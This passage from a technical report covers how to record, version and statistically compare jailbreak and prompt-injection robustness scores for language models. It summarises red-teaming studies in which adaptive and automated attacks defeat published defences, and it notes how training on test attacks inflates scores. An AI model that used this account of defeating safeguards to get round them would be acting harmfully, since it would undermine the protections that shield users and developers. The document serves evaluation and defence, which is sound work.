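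If a share d of n goals changes result, and the changes in each direction roughly cancel out, the 95% margin of error on the change in the success rate is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

A margin of 3 points requires about 430 goals when d is 10%, and about 770 when d is 18%, as it was for two of Kaya's 4-bit copies.

The old score can stand if the whole confidence interval for the change in score falls within a tolerance chosen in advance. Finding no statistically significant change isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely detect a real one.

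Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than 3 percentage points. That may suit a model that fails on 20% of attacks, but it is too loose for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time in the coding test, and that rate could rise sixfold without triggering a review. For very robust models, the tolerance should be a proportion of the old rate, and checking it will require many more goals.

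## What the record should contain

The hashes, settings and dates described above identify the system under test. A robustness record must also describe the attack, the judge and the result, preferably in a form that other people's software can read. Several existing formats could hold some of this information, but none has a separate field for each item.

### Existing formats

Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. A card can hold any robustness result, because most of it is free text. But software can't reliably extract an attack success rate (ASR) from a paragraph, and nothing prompts a developer who has left out the number of attempts allowed to the attacker to add it.

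Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has long let developers add scores to a block of metadata at the top of the card. In February 2026 it introduced separate result files, which sit in the model's repository (the folder of weights and other files that users download). According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, each result must include a benchmark, a task and a score. The submitter can add the benchmark's exact version, a date, a link and notes. The format has no field for a confidence interval, a judge, an attempt budget or the version of the model. If the submitter leaves out the date, the site uses the time the file entered the repository, which could be months after the test. Hugging Face also has to approve each benchmark, so testers can't post results for any attack suite they choose.

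*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed format from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers. A record in version 0.2.2 shows who ran the test, whether they work for the model's developer, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. It also shows whether a higher or lower score is better, which is useful because a robust model has a high robust accuracy but a low ASR. The record has fields for the judge, the judge's instructions and a confidence interval, and it can link to a second file containing every response.

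The format has no dedicated field for a threat model or the judge's error rates. Testers can put them under "additional details", but if one tester writes "tries" and another writes "attack budget" for the same thing, software won't match the two.

Most of the fields are optional, so that the coalition can include old results from papers and leaderboards. Contributors often leave these fields empty. In May 2026 the coalition's database held about 230,000 results, and almost 99% of them didn't identify the service that ran the model. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included the temperature.

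The EvalEval Coalition is still revising the format. Its *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments. One commenter wants the format to require a link to the weights of every open model. Another points out that an overall average looks the same as the individual results it was computed from. In a robustness record, a reader could mistake an average over eleven attacks for the success rate of a single attack.

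CycloneDX and SPDX, which come from software security, are formats for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 an international standard, and the format covers machine-learning models as well as ordinary software. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends identifying a model on Hugging Face by its commit hash, which identifies the state of the whole repository at one moment. In CycloneDX, a test result has a name, a value, an optional subset of the test and an optional confidence interval. The guide mentions jailbreaks only in an example of an ethical consideration, written as a sentence with no score.

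The guide also gives the wrong confidence interval for the model Qwen-7B's score on a knowledge test. The score is 58.2%, but the interval runs from 94.28 to 95.72. The writer seems to have confused the 95% confidence level with the score. With about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4% to 59.0%. A better format could let software reject such an entry by checking that the score falls inside the interval.

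OWASP announced version 2.0 of CycloneDX for autumn 2026. That version allows a threat model to be a separate document and records each claim with a date, its evidence and the name of whoever made it. A developer's result could then appear beside an independent tester's, even if the two disagree.

SPDX has had fields for AI models since version 3.0, released in 2024. They include metrics, limitations and a safety risk assessment, but nothing specific to attacks.

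The table shows where the main parts of a robustness result would go in the three structured formats described above that have fields for test results.

| Information | Hugging Face result file | Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No field | Model identifier | Commit hash |
| Threat model | Notes | Additional details | Prose |
| Attacker's attempt budget | Notes | Additional details | Name of the metric |
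| Judge | Notes | Own fields | Name of the metric |
| Judge's error rates | Notes | Additional details | No field in the metric |
| Confidence interval | Notes | Own field | Own field |
| Individual responses | Link | Linked file with a hash | Link |

A group that wants to publish robustness results now could use Every Eval Ever and agree on standard names for the missing details. CycloneDX similarly lets an organisation register a prefix and define its own named properties under it.

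### The AI Risk Database

In March 2023, the security company Robust Intelligence launched a free database of test results for public models. The company's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) describes entries for more than 170,000 models. Users could look up an exact version by its commit hash and find scores for security, fairness and reliability, along with vulnerability reports from outside researchers.

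The security tests included Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and swaps of letters or synonyms in text. Half of the image classifiers tested failed 40% of the adversarial attacks. Robust Intelligence could test a model only if its developer had named a dataset that the company could find, so many of the 170,000 entries probably had no attack results.

Robust Intelligence graded each model by comparing its pass rate with those of the other models in the database. As with the MLCommons grades, a model's score could therefore change even if the model hadn't. Storing the number of attacks passed and failed would have avoided this.

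MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, joined the project later in 2023, and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. Buyers and regulators will need the history for many years. It shouldn't depend on one company's product plans, so at least one other organisation should hold a copy.

### MLCommons' records for auditors

Goel and colleagues list seven records that an organisation should keep when it uses the MLCommons benchmark. They designed the list to fit ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so it covers the organisation's decisions as well as the test:

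1. a manifest for the benchmark version, with its random seeds, judge configuration, scoring rules and grade boundaries;
2. the hardware and software that ran the test;
3. a run log and a registry of hashes;
4. the results for each type of harm, with and without attack;
5. an updated assessment of the risks;
6. the safeguards that the organisation chose, and why;
7. the minutes of the management meeting that reviewed the results.

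An auditor could use the manifest and the run log to recalculate the score instead of trusting a summary. If Heron 1.1 later caused harm, the records of decisions would show whether its managers knew that 43% of adaptive jailbreaks had worked, and what they did about it.

The list doesn't include the judge's error rates, although Goel and colleagues ask elsewhere for evidence of how well the organisation calibrated its judge. It also has no entry for attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

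### A complete example

The table below is a record for the invented Heron 2.0 on suite B, the adaptive jailbreaks. Suites A and C would each have their own record.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Number 31, format 1.0; replaces no earlier record | Citing a result that the tester has since corrected |
| Model | Heron 2.0; hashes of all weight files | Applying the result to other weights with the same name |
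| Deployed system | System prompt 14; input filter 3.2 on; no tools; reasoning off | Crediting the weights with attacks that the filter stopped |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; replies of up to 1,024 tokens | Blaming the model for a change in settings |
| Threat model | A user who can send text and read replies, but has no access to the weights, wants prohibited help | Treating the result as evidence about prompt injection |
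| Attack suite | Suite B, version 1.3; 200 goals; hash of the goal list | Comparing results for different goals |
| Attacker | Name, version and instructions of the model that writes the attacks | Mistaking a weaker attacker for a stronger target |
| Attempt budget | One attack and up to 20 revisions per goal; stops at the first counted success | Comparing 21 attempts with one |
| Success rule and judge | Reply gives specific, usable help; judge's name, version and instructions | Mistaking a stricter judge for a safer model |
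| Judge's errors | In 600 human-labelled replies chosen from earlier trial runs on the same system, missed 9 of 60 successes and wrongly counted 3 of 540 failures | Treating the ASR as exact |
| Result | 42 of 200 goals (21%); 42 of 3,696 attempts (1.1%); lower is better | Comparing a share of goals with a share of attempts |
| 95% interval | 15% to 27% of goals; sampling error only | Treating a small difference as real |
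| Technical failures | 12 timeouts, all rerun | Counting a crash as resistance |
| Usefulness | 88% of ordinary questions correct; 4% of harmless requests refused | Rewarding a model that refuses everything |
| Tester | Developer's security team; no outside check | Reading a company's own result as independent |
| Dates | Test on 7–9 September 2026; record on 14 September | Taking the publication date for the test date |
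| Exposure | Developer trained on suite A's attacks, but not suite B's | Mistaking familiarity with the test for general robustness |
| Exclusions | Images and languages other than English not run; prompt injection not run | Reading a blank as a pass |
| Log | All 3,696 attempts; restricted access; hash of the file | Losing the chance to score the run again |

The judge wrongly counted only 0.56% of failed attempts as successes, but these mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, and an attacker who fails at a goal makes 21. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will count about 11% of unachieved goals as successes, so about 20 of the 42 counted successes could be false. A person can read 42 replies in an afternoon, so it would be sensible for the tester to check them all and record how many were real successes. Finding the successes that the judge missed would take much longer, because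 they could be anywhere among the other 3,654 replies.

The record should include the suite's version number because test authors fix mistakes in the suite, including in the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Versioning and Changelog Policy* gives each test a version number, and its sample entry for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, describes a correction to how the software selects the judge model. If a record gives only the name "StrongREJECT", readers can't tell whether the tester ran the benchmark before or after such a correction.

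Every field should have an entry, even if the entry is "unknown". In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA revised its minimum contents for software bills of materials and now asks authors to distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026). The revised minimum contents apply to AI systems but include no fields specific to them. CISA and its G7 partners cover AI in separate, voluntary guidance, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

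A robustness record needs to mark missing details as either "unknown" or "withheld", and missing tests as "not run". A buyer could ask the developer for a withheld filter version, but would have to commission a new test if nobody had tried prompt injection.

### Why to keep every attempt

A total can't be broken down once the individual results are gone. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* keeps a separate row for each time a model tries a problem. In its example, a model answers two questions three times each, getting the first right twice and the second right once. If these were attacks and a right answer were a successful attack, 50% of attempts would have succeeded, but the attacker would have achieved 100% of the goals. Anyone with the six rows can calculate both figures, as well as the success rate when attackers are limited to one or two attempts per goal, but the 50% alone isn't enough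 to calculate the others.

Keeping the full text of each prompt and reply also lets testers rescore an old run with a better judge. Heron 1.1 had an ASR of 43% on suite B, or 86 goals, compared with 21% for Heron 2.0. Suppose the developer switched to a more accurate judge between the two versions, then used it to rescore the old replies. The new judge counts 30 of the 86 successes as failures, but finds 6 successes that the old judge missed. Heron 1.1 now has 62 successes, or 31%, and the improvement between versions shrinks from 22 points to 10.

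Rescoring can't fully correct the results if the attack stops at its first counted success. For those 30 goals, the attacker stopped early because the old judge wrongly counted a success, and some of the remaining attempts might have worked. If the attacker had eventually succeeded on all 30, Heron 1.1 would have had 92 successes, or 46%. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by using the whole attempt budget for every goal. For Heron 2.0, that would have taken 504 more attempts, an increase of about 14%. Even then, an attacker that uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next might have made different attempts under the new judge.

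The old verdicts should stay in the log alongside the new ones, as they do in AIMS's copy of JailbreakBench, so readers can see how much a score changed because of the judge.

Saved replies can also reveal faults unrelated to the judge. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 published tests on three models and compared the individual results. In one test, the model Pythia had originally scored zero because all its saved replies were empty. In the rerun, it produced text and got some answers right. A jailbreak test would probably count an empty reply as safe, so the same fault could make a model look perfectly robust. In another test, the old and new runs followed the same procedure but used different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. A hash of the goal list would expose that kind of mismatch.

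Each row should therefore include:

- a code for the goal, and the attempt number;
- the full prompt as the system received it, and the full reply;
- any action by a filter, and any timeout or technical error;
- the time, and any settings that changed between attempts;
- every judge's verdict, with the judge's version.

For a conversation or a task with tools, the row should include every message and tool result, because the attack may have succeeded several steps before the final reply.

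Storing all this costs little, since the log for Heron 2.0 would probably take up less than 50 megabytes. Running tests again can cost far more. Batzner and colleagues estimated that reproducing the results in their database on a mid-priced model would cost about $220,000, even assuming short questions and answers. If a provider has retired a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run the test again.

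### Keeping hazardous logs

A jailbreak log may contain attacks that still work and replies that would help someone build a weapon. Publishing the whole log could cause harm, but deleting it would make rescoring impossible.

The tester can split the log into a public part and a restricted part. The public part would contain a code for each goal, the type of harm, the attempt number and each judge's verdict. This is enough to recalculate the ASR, compare two versions goal by goal and estimate how difficult each goal was. The restricted part would contain the prompts and replies. The tester should encrypt it, name the people who can read it and keep a second copy with an outside body, such as a government testing institute, in case the developer shuts down or deletes its copy.

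Sending every logged reply to a judge hosted by another company for rescoring would spread the hazardous material further, so the new judge should run where the log is stored. The outside body could do the rescoring itself and publish only the new verdicts.

The tester can publish a hash of the restricted file on the same day as the score. An auditor who later gets access can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since then. Recomputing it requires the whole file, but if the tester publishes a separate hash for each row, the auditor can choose 100 rows at random and check only those.

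Hashes of individual rows can leak information, however. Someone who guesses a prompt can compute its hash and see whether it matches. Identical text also has an identical hash, so repeated hashes may reveal which replies are the same short refusal. To prevent this, the tester can add a long random string, called a salt, to each row before computing the hash, and store the salt in the restricted file.

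Some logs need less protection. AIMS publishes JailbreakBench responses openly, and a log of failed attempts to make a shopping assistant recommend the wrong hotel would harm nobody. Some attack text becomes less dangerous once developers have fixed the weakness and retired the affected models, so the record could include a date for reviewing the restrictions. Replies containing dangerous technical information may need to stay restricted indefinitely, because they would help an attacker whichever model wrote them.

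### The model's repository or a separate registry

People are most likely to see a record if it sits in the repository with the weights. Anyone who downloads the model then gets the record too, without needing to know that a registry exists. Hugging Face also uses Git, which keeps every earlier version of a file and, as InfoQ (2026) points out, shows who added or changed each result and when.

A file released with the weights can't contain results that testers obtain later. If a researcher finds a new jailbreak for Heron 2.0 in December, the developer can update the repository, but copies downloaded in September will still show only the September result.

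The developer also controls the repository. Anyone can propose a result for a model on Hugging Face, but the model's owner can reject the proposal or hide the result. That helps keep out spam and mistakes, but it also lets a developer remove an accurate result that makes its model look bad. Closed models usually have no public repository.

The record should identify the model by the hashes of its weight files rather than by a commit hash. A commit hash covers every file in the repository, so adding a result changes the hash even though the weights are the same. A result file also can't contain the hash of the commit that adds it, because writing the hash into the file would change the hash.

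A separate registry can hold results for open and closed models, from any tester, for as long as someone maintains it. In the EvalEval Coalition's database, nobody can edit a record once it has been accepted. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a note pointing to the replacement. The coalition plans to mark faulty records as retracted and contested ones as disputed, without deleting either. It doesn't decide which of two valid results is correct, so it would keep both 63.7 and 48.8, the scores that different testing software produced for the same model on one knowledge test.

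Many people who download a model will never look in a registry, so the EvalEval Coalition lets contributors put a short result on Hugging Face with a link to the full record in the coalition's database. Its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that does this and warns the contributor if the model's page already shows a different score. The tool covers four benchmarks, all of which test knowledge or reasoning, so it would have to be extended to handle robustness results.

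I would keep the full robustness records in a registry and link to them from the model's repository. The link should lead to a page that lists every result to date for the exact weights in that repository. The file beside the weights could include the original score for people working offline, as long as it also includes the date and a warning that later tests may have found more weaknesses. A provider of a closed model could put the same kind of link in its documentation, next to the exact model identifier.

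## How scores change between versions and over time

A model's score can change between versions because the developer changed the model or because the attacks changed. Plotting a registry's scores as a line doesn't show which of these happened.

### Versions against suites

The table below continues the invented history of Heron. In suite B, a language model writes and revises the jailbreaks, and each new edition of the suite uses a stronger attacker. Before each release, the developer trains the new version on attacks from the existing editions. The figures show the share of 200 goals for which Heron resisted the attack.

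| Version | Suite B 1.3 | Suite B 2.0 | Suite B 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2.0 | 79% | 70% | 62% |
| Heron 2.1 | 90% | 66% | 57% |
| Heron 2.2 | 96% | 85% | 51% |

If the developer keeps publishing results for suite B 1.3, readers see the score rise from 79% to 96%, even though resistance to the newest attacks fell from 62% to 51%.

Scores in a column show how versions compare under the same attacks, and scores in a row show how much attackers have improved. The headline figures from each release form the diagonal (79%, 66%, 51%), which mixes differences between versions with improvements in the attacks.

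The fall from 79% to 66% can't be divided between the model upgrade and the new edition, because each one's effect depends on which comes first. Moving Heron 2.0 to the new edition lowers the score by 9 points, and upgrading to Heron 2.1 then lowers it by another 4. Upgrading first raises the score by 11 points, and moving to the new edition then lowers it by 24. A reader needs all four scores to see that the upgrade helped against old attacks and hurt against new ones.

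Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a table of this kind in *GPT-Red*. At OpenAI, they trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, then ran successive checkpoints of the attacker against successive checkpoints of a defender. Later attackers did better against almost every defender. During training, the attacker's success rate against its current opponent rose and fell as the defender learned to block one approach and the attacker found another, so that rate alone would have shown little of the progress on either side.

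Published results usually fill only a few cells of a scorecard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 prompt injections. On an earlier edition with 1,130 attacks, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Comparing that older rate with Astra's would show an improvement of 11.5 percentage points instead of 18.5. Astra ran with its safeguards on, so some of the improvement may come from them rather than the model's weights.

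A scorecard should identify the exact model version tested, because one name can refer to several versions. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and that scores in earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones.

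### When the model changes

More training can make a model easier to attack. One example is Tulu 3, the open model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested at each of its four training stages. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) after ten steps on 200 harmful requests, and the compute the template attack needed to reach 50% risk.

| Training stage | ASR, templates | ASR, rewording by another model | Compute to 50% risk, templates |
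|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to respond to users | 100% | 100% | 9.2 TFLOPs |
| After example conversations | 50% | 42% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
| After preferences between replies | 67% | 75% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

Training on example conversations cut the template attack's success rate from 100% to 50%, but the later stages raised it to 90%. Developers normally release the model from the last stage. A history with only the first and last rows would show a modest improvement and omit the drop to 50%.

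Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that the rewards in the final stage may have discouraged careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation. The losses under the template attack are far larger than the margins of error of about 2 points. A developer who runs the attack suite after each stage would at least know which stage reduced robustness. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not be worthwhile, because the later stages presumably improved something else.

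A new release can also be stronger against one kind of misuse and no better against the rest. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, using the same jailbreaks and harmful goals. Of 500 expert-built jailbreaks, 10 were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and the random search also found more on it overall.

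The biology result is unlikely to be chance. If the versions were equally robust and the ten jailbreaks independent, the same version would do better against all ten only about once in 500 tests. But the jailbreaks shared components, so they probably weren't independent. A jailbreak that fell from 55 of the 72 goals to 53 would also no longer count as universal, though it would be almost as dangerous. Each jailbreak's success rate on both versions would show whether Grok 4.5 blocked it or only weakened it.

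The same comparison can't show how robustness changed between versions of the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in the newer Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models could be much more robust than the older ones, or less robust, and the results would be the same.

### When the attacks change

A score can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest published defences for image classifiers, and nearly all of them scored lower than before. They noted that even researchers who tried to follow the existing testing guidelines could get unreliable results. The same year, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

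Language model defences have also scored much worse when retested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One model specially trained to resist prompt injection had failed on 2% of a fixed set of attacks, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

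One filter did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that it was the best of the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and warn that the results aren't necessarily comparable. They also gave their attacks a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take.

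A score can also depend on what the attacker knows. Against a defence called MELON, the attack success rate was 76% when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did. A score measured before a developer publishes a defence's design may therefore be too favourable once the design is public.

Automated attackers have also improved quickly. On some scenarios in the 2025 study, human participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the automated attacker of the same name succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public competition, compared with 13% for humans. The two human figures count different things, since the first pools all participants' efforts. But the 84% and 13% are for the same target model, so by July 2026 a score for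 GPT-5.1 based on the human attacks would have been far too optimistic.

### What an old score still shows

If the weights and the rest of the system stay the same, only the results of failed attacks can go out of date, because a better attacker might succeed where they failed. An old attack success rate (ASR) is therefore still a lower bound on what attackers can achieve on those goals, apart from errors by the judge.

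Combining results from several suites can raise that limit. Suite B 1.3 achieved 42 of the 200 goals against Heron 2.0, and suite B 3.0 achieved 76. If 30 goals appear in both lists, the two versions together achieved 42 + 76 − 30 = 88 goals, or 44%. That is the figure to show a buyer, since a real attacker can choose between the old attacks and the new ones. The "best known" column in RobustBench serves the same purpose.

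The limit can fall only if the system changes. For example, the developer of a hosted model may add a filter that blocks some of the 88 attacks, and the tester then has to start a new row.

Old scores are also still evidence about unskilled attackers, many of whom copy published jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues got past filters with their own attacks, but they think filters remain useful against such people. An old score near zero is very weak evidence about skilled attackers, though. Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

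### Training on the test

A developer can improve a score by training the model on the attacks used in the test. This is legitimate, since adversarial training is the main way to make a model robust, but the score then measures how well the model withstands attacks it was trained on.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as it uses for the later training of a GPT-5 model, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which text from the user is meant to override the developer's instructions. The model had already been trained against GPT-Red, so the result mainly shows that the training worked.

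Other tests of GPT-5.6 give very different figures:

| Test | Link to the training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks and scenarios withheld from training | Same attacker, harder or unfamiliar attacks | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Different attackers, older attacks | 0% |
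| Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, 15 attempts | Different attackers, newer attacks | 27.0% |

The tests also differ in ways unrelated to training. Most of the rates are per attempt, but the 27.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that labelling errors and ambiguous cases sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, the 0.05% alone gives a poor idea of how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

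Held-out attacks are attacks that the developer keeps out of training. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one set of tasks in each area, such as web search, and all tasks in agentic coding. If a model resists the weaker half but not the stronger half, it has probably learned to recognise particular attacks without becoming more robust in general.

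All of those attacks came from GPT-Red, so they don't show how well the model would resist a different kind of attacker. For Astra, OpenAI therefore took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that had produced no training data. A scorecard should list the two halves separately. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks overall, but its rate against the unfamiliar attacker could be as low as 83% if it refused every prompt from the familiar one.

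The most informative test uses an attacker the developer has never trained against and lets it adapt to the new version. Old attacks aren't enough, even from such an attacker. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but people had written those attacks for earlier models and couldn't adjust them.

Attacks also stop being held out once the developer uses them to choose between checkpoints or trains the next version on them. The exposure field in each version's record should record any such use, and an outside tester should keep some attacks that the developer never sees.

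### Attacks chosen because they beat the old version

Testers often build a suite from attacks that worked on an earlier model, which makes the newer one look better than it is. Suppose two versions are equally robust, and each independently fails on a random 20% of the same 1,000 attacks. If a tester runs only the 200 attacks that beat the old version on the new one, it fails on about 40 of them. The failure rate appears to have dropped from 100% to 20%, although the new version is no more robust.

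Real attacks overlap more than this, but the bias can still be large. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defending models, attacks that beat one model often failed on the others. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower than Astra on its fixed jailbreaks, because attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. The comparison would be fairer if the attacker spent the same effort on each version, or if testers chose the attacks by their success on an unrelated model.

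### Detecting a regression

Suppose attacks achieve 20 of 500 goals against one version and 32 of 500 against the next. The ASR has risen from 4.0% to 6.4%, so successful attacks are 60% more common. If the two runs are independent, the 95% interval for the change is

$$2.4\pm1.96\times100\sqrt{\frac{0.040\times0.960}{500}+\frac{0.064\times0.936}{500}}\approx2.4\pm2.7\ \text{points}$$

The interval runs from a small fall to a rise of about 5 points. Equally robust versions would differ by at least the observed amount about 9% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The test doesn't show that the versions are equally robust, either. If the true rates were 4.0% and 6.4%, a test with 500 goals would miss the difference about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,340 goals for each version.

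Developers can easily misread a difference that isn't statistically significant. In OpenAI's August tests, the share of unsafe replies to difficult requests about extremism rose from 5.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the two models as comparable on these requests because the difference wasn't significant.

A paired test can often detect a difference between versions better with the same number of goals. The tester runs the same 500 goals on both versions and looks only at those whose result changed, because goals that the attacker achieved against both versions, or neither, don't help show which is weaker. The table shows two ways the totals of 20 and 32 could arise.

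| Attacker achieved the goal against | Much overlap | Little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 16 | 2 |
| Only the old version | 4 | 18 |
| Only the new version | 16 | 30 |
| Neither version | 464 | 450 |

If the versions are equally robust, each changed result is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of goals achieved only against the new version and c the number achieved only against the old one. The tester then calculates

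$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treats a value above 1.96 as evidence of a regression. This is McNemar's test. With much overlap, z is 12/√20, or 2.7, and the new version is probably weaker. With little overlap, z is 12/√48, or 1.7, and the question stays open. When there are few changed results, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives about 1% for the first case and 11% for the second.

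The paired test needs the result for every goal, so a tester can run it only if someone kept the log. An adaptive attacker will send different messages to each version, but the tester can still pair the results by goal.

Some results will change by chance even if the model doesn't, so the tester can run each goal several times on both versions and compare the two success rates for that goal.

### Cisco's three-point threshold

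Conley and Chang propose a release rule that covers six parts of the test: the three types of prompt template and the three types of content with the highest success rates. If the success rate for any of them rises by more than 3 percentage points, the release is held for review. Setting a numerical rule in advance is much better than deciding after seeing the results, when people want to ship, though the choice of 3 points is harder to defend.

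Conley and Chang chose the threshold to exceed the largest margin of error in their single-turn results, which was 2.11 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. But that margin applies to one model's overall score on 2,006 prompts. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 2.11 × √2, or 2.98 points, so the threshold only just exceeds it.

The rule applies to parts of the test, which have fewer prompts and larger margins of error. Suppose one of the six parts has 100 prompts, and random variation changes the result on 10 of them. An unchanged model would then seem to worsen by more than 3 points about one time in six. With six independent parts of this size, about two-thirds of harmless releases would go to review. The real parts overlap, so the figure would be lower, but reviewers may still learn to ignore the warnings.

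A 3-point threshold is too loose for a robust model, because even a statistically clear regression can pass. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 44 of the 2,006 prompts. If its successor failed on 70, the overall score would rise by 1.3 points, give or take 1.0.

The rule also compares each release only with the previous one, so a model could lose 2.9 points in each of five releases, 14.5 points in all, without ever triggering a review.

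A paired interval for the change in success rate would deal with most of these problems. If the whole interval lies above zero, the new version has probably regressed, and the developer holds the release for review. If the whole interval lies below a set tolerance, say a quarter of the old success rate, any regression is small enough to accept. If both hold, the regression is real but small, and a reviewer can decide quickly. If neither holds, the developer runs more goals.

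With six parts to check, 99% intervals would keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. The developer should also compare each release with the most robust earlier version to catch a slow decline.

### Retesting old versions

Testing every version on every edition of a suite soon becomes a lot of work, since ten versions and ten editions make 100 pairings. If each version is tested only on the edition current at its release and the ones immediately before and after, 28 pairings are enough to link them all. Comparisons between distant versions then depend on a chain of comparisons between closer ones, and the errors add up along the chain.

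Three additions would make the chain more reliable:

- Every version that people still use should face each new edition, however old the version is. In August 2026, that would have included both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- An open-weight model should face every edition as an anchor, because its weights never change.
- A hosted model should face the newest edition shortly before its provider retires it.

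Testers should keep running known attacks when they add new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both regression tests of Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing and new rounds with the latest automated attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also said that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Testers chose the known jailbreaks because they beat older versions, so these jailbreaks are useful for checking that old attacks still fail, but not for measuring how much a model has improved.

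### Retiring a suite

A test suite's score stops being a useful headline figure when every recent version scores close to 100%. GPT-5.5 Instant and, later, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 100% on OpenAI's test of prompt injections in connected services such as email. OpenAI dropped the test in September because recent models had saturated it. Meanwhile, Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0% of cases, though possibly against a different version.

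Testers should also stop using a suite for the headline score if its attacks have leaked into training data or if they find a serious fault in its judge. They should give the date and reason, and run the last model version on both the old suite and its replacement. Without both scores, nobody can tell whether a jump in the next score comes from the model or the test.

A retired attack suite's column should stay in the table because it holds the evidence of earlier weaknesses. A small sample from the suite is still worth running on each release, since later training can bring back a weakness that earlier training removed. A sample of 300 independent attacks is enough to put the upper limit on the success rate near 1% if none succeeds.

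### Marking old scores

Scores can become outdated for several reasons, and readers should treat each case differently. Labeling them all "old" would not distinguish a score that was wrong from one that was right when the testers published it.

| Mark | When to use it | What the score is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Newest edition, on a system people can still use | Choosing a model now |
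| Superseded by a stronger attack | A later test achieved more goals against the same system | A lower limit on attack success |
| Earlier system | The developer has changed the weights, filters or settings | Comparison with later versions |
| Suite retired | The suite no longer separates recent versions | Checking for old weaknesses |
| Corrected | The testers made a mistake | Only for seeing what changed |

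One score can have several marks. For example, Heron 2.0's 79% on suite B 1.3 has one mark because it describes an earlier system and another because stronger attacks have superseded the score.

Astra's system card has a change log that could serve as a model for the "corrected" mark. It records that OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September 2026, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the test. On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Because those results come from new versions of the tests, they add a column to the table instead of correcting the earlier scores.

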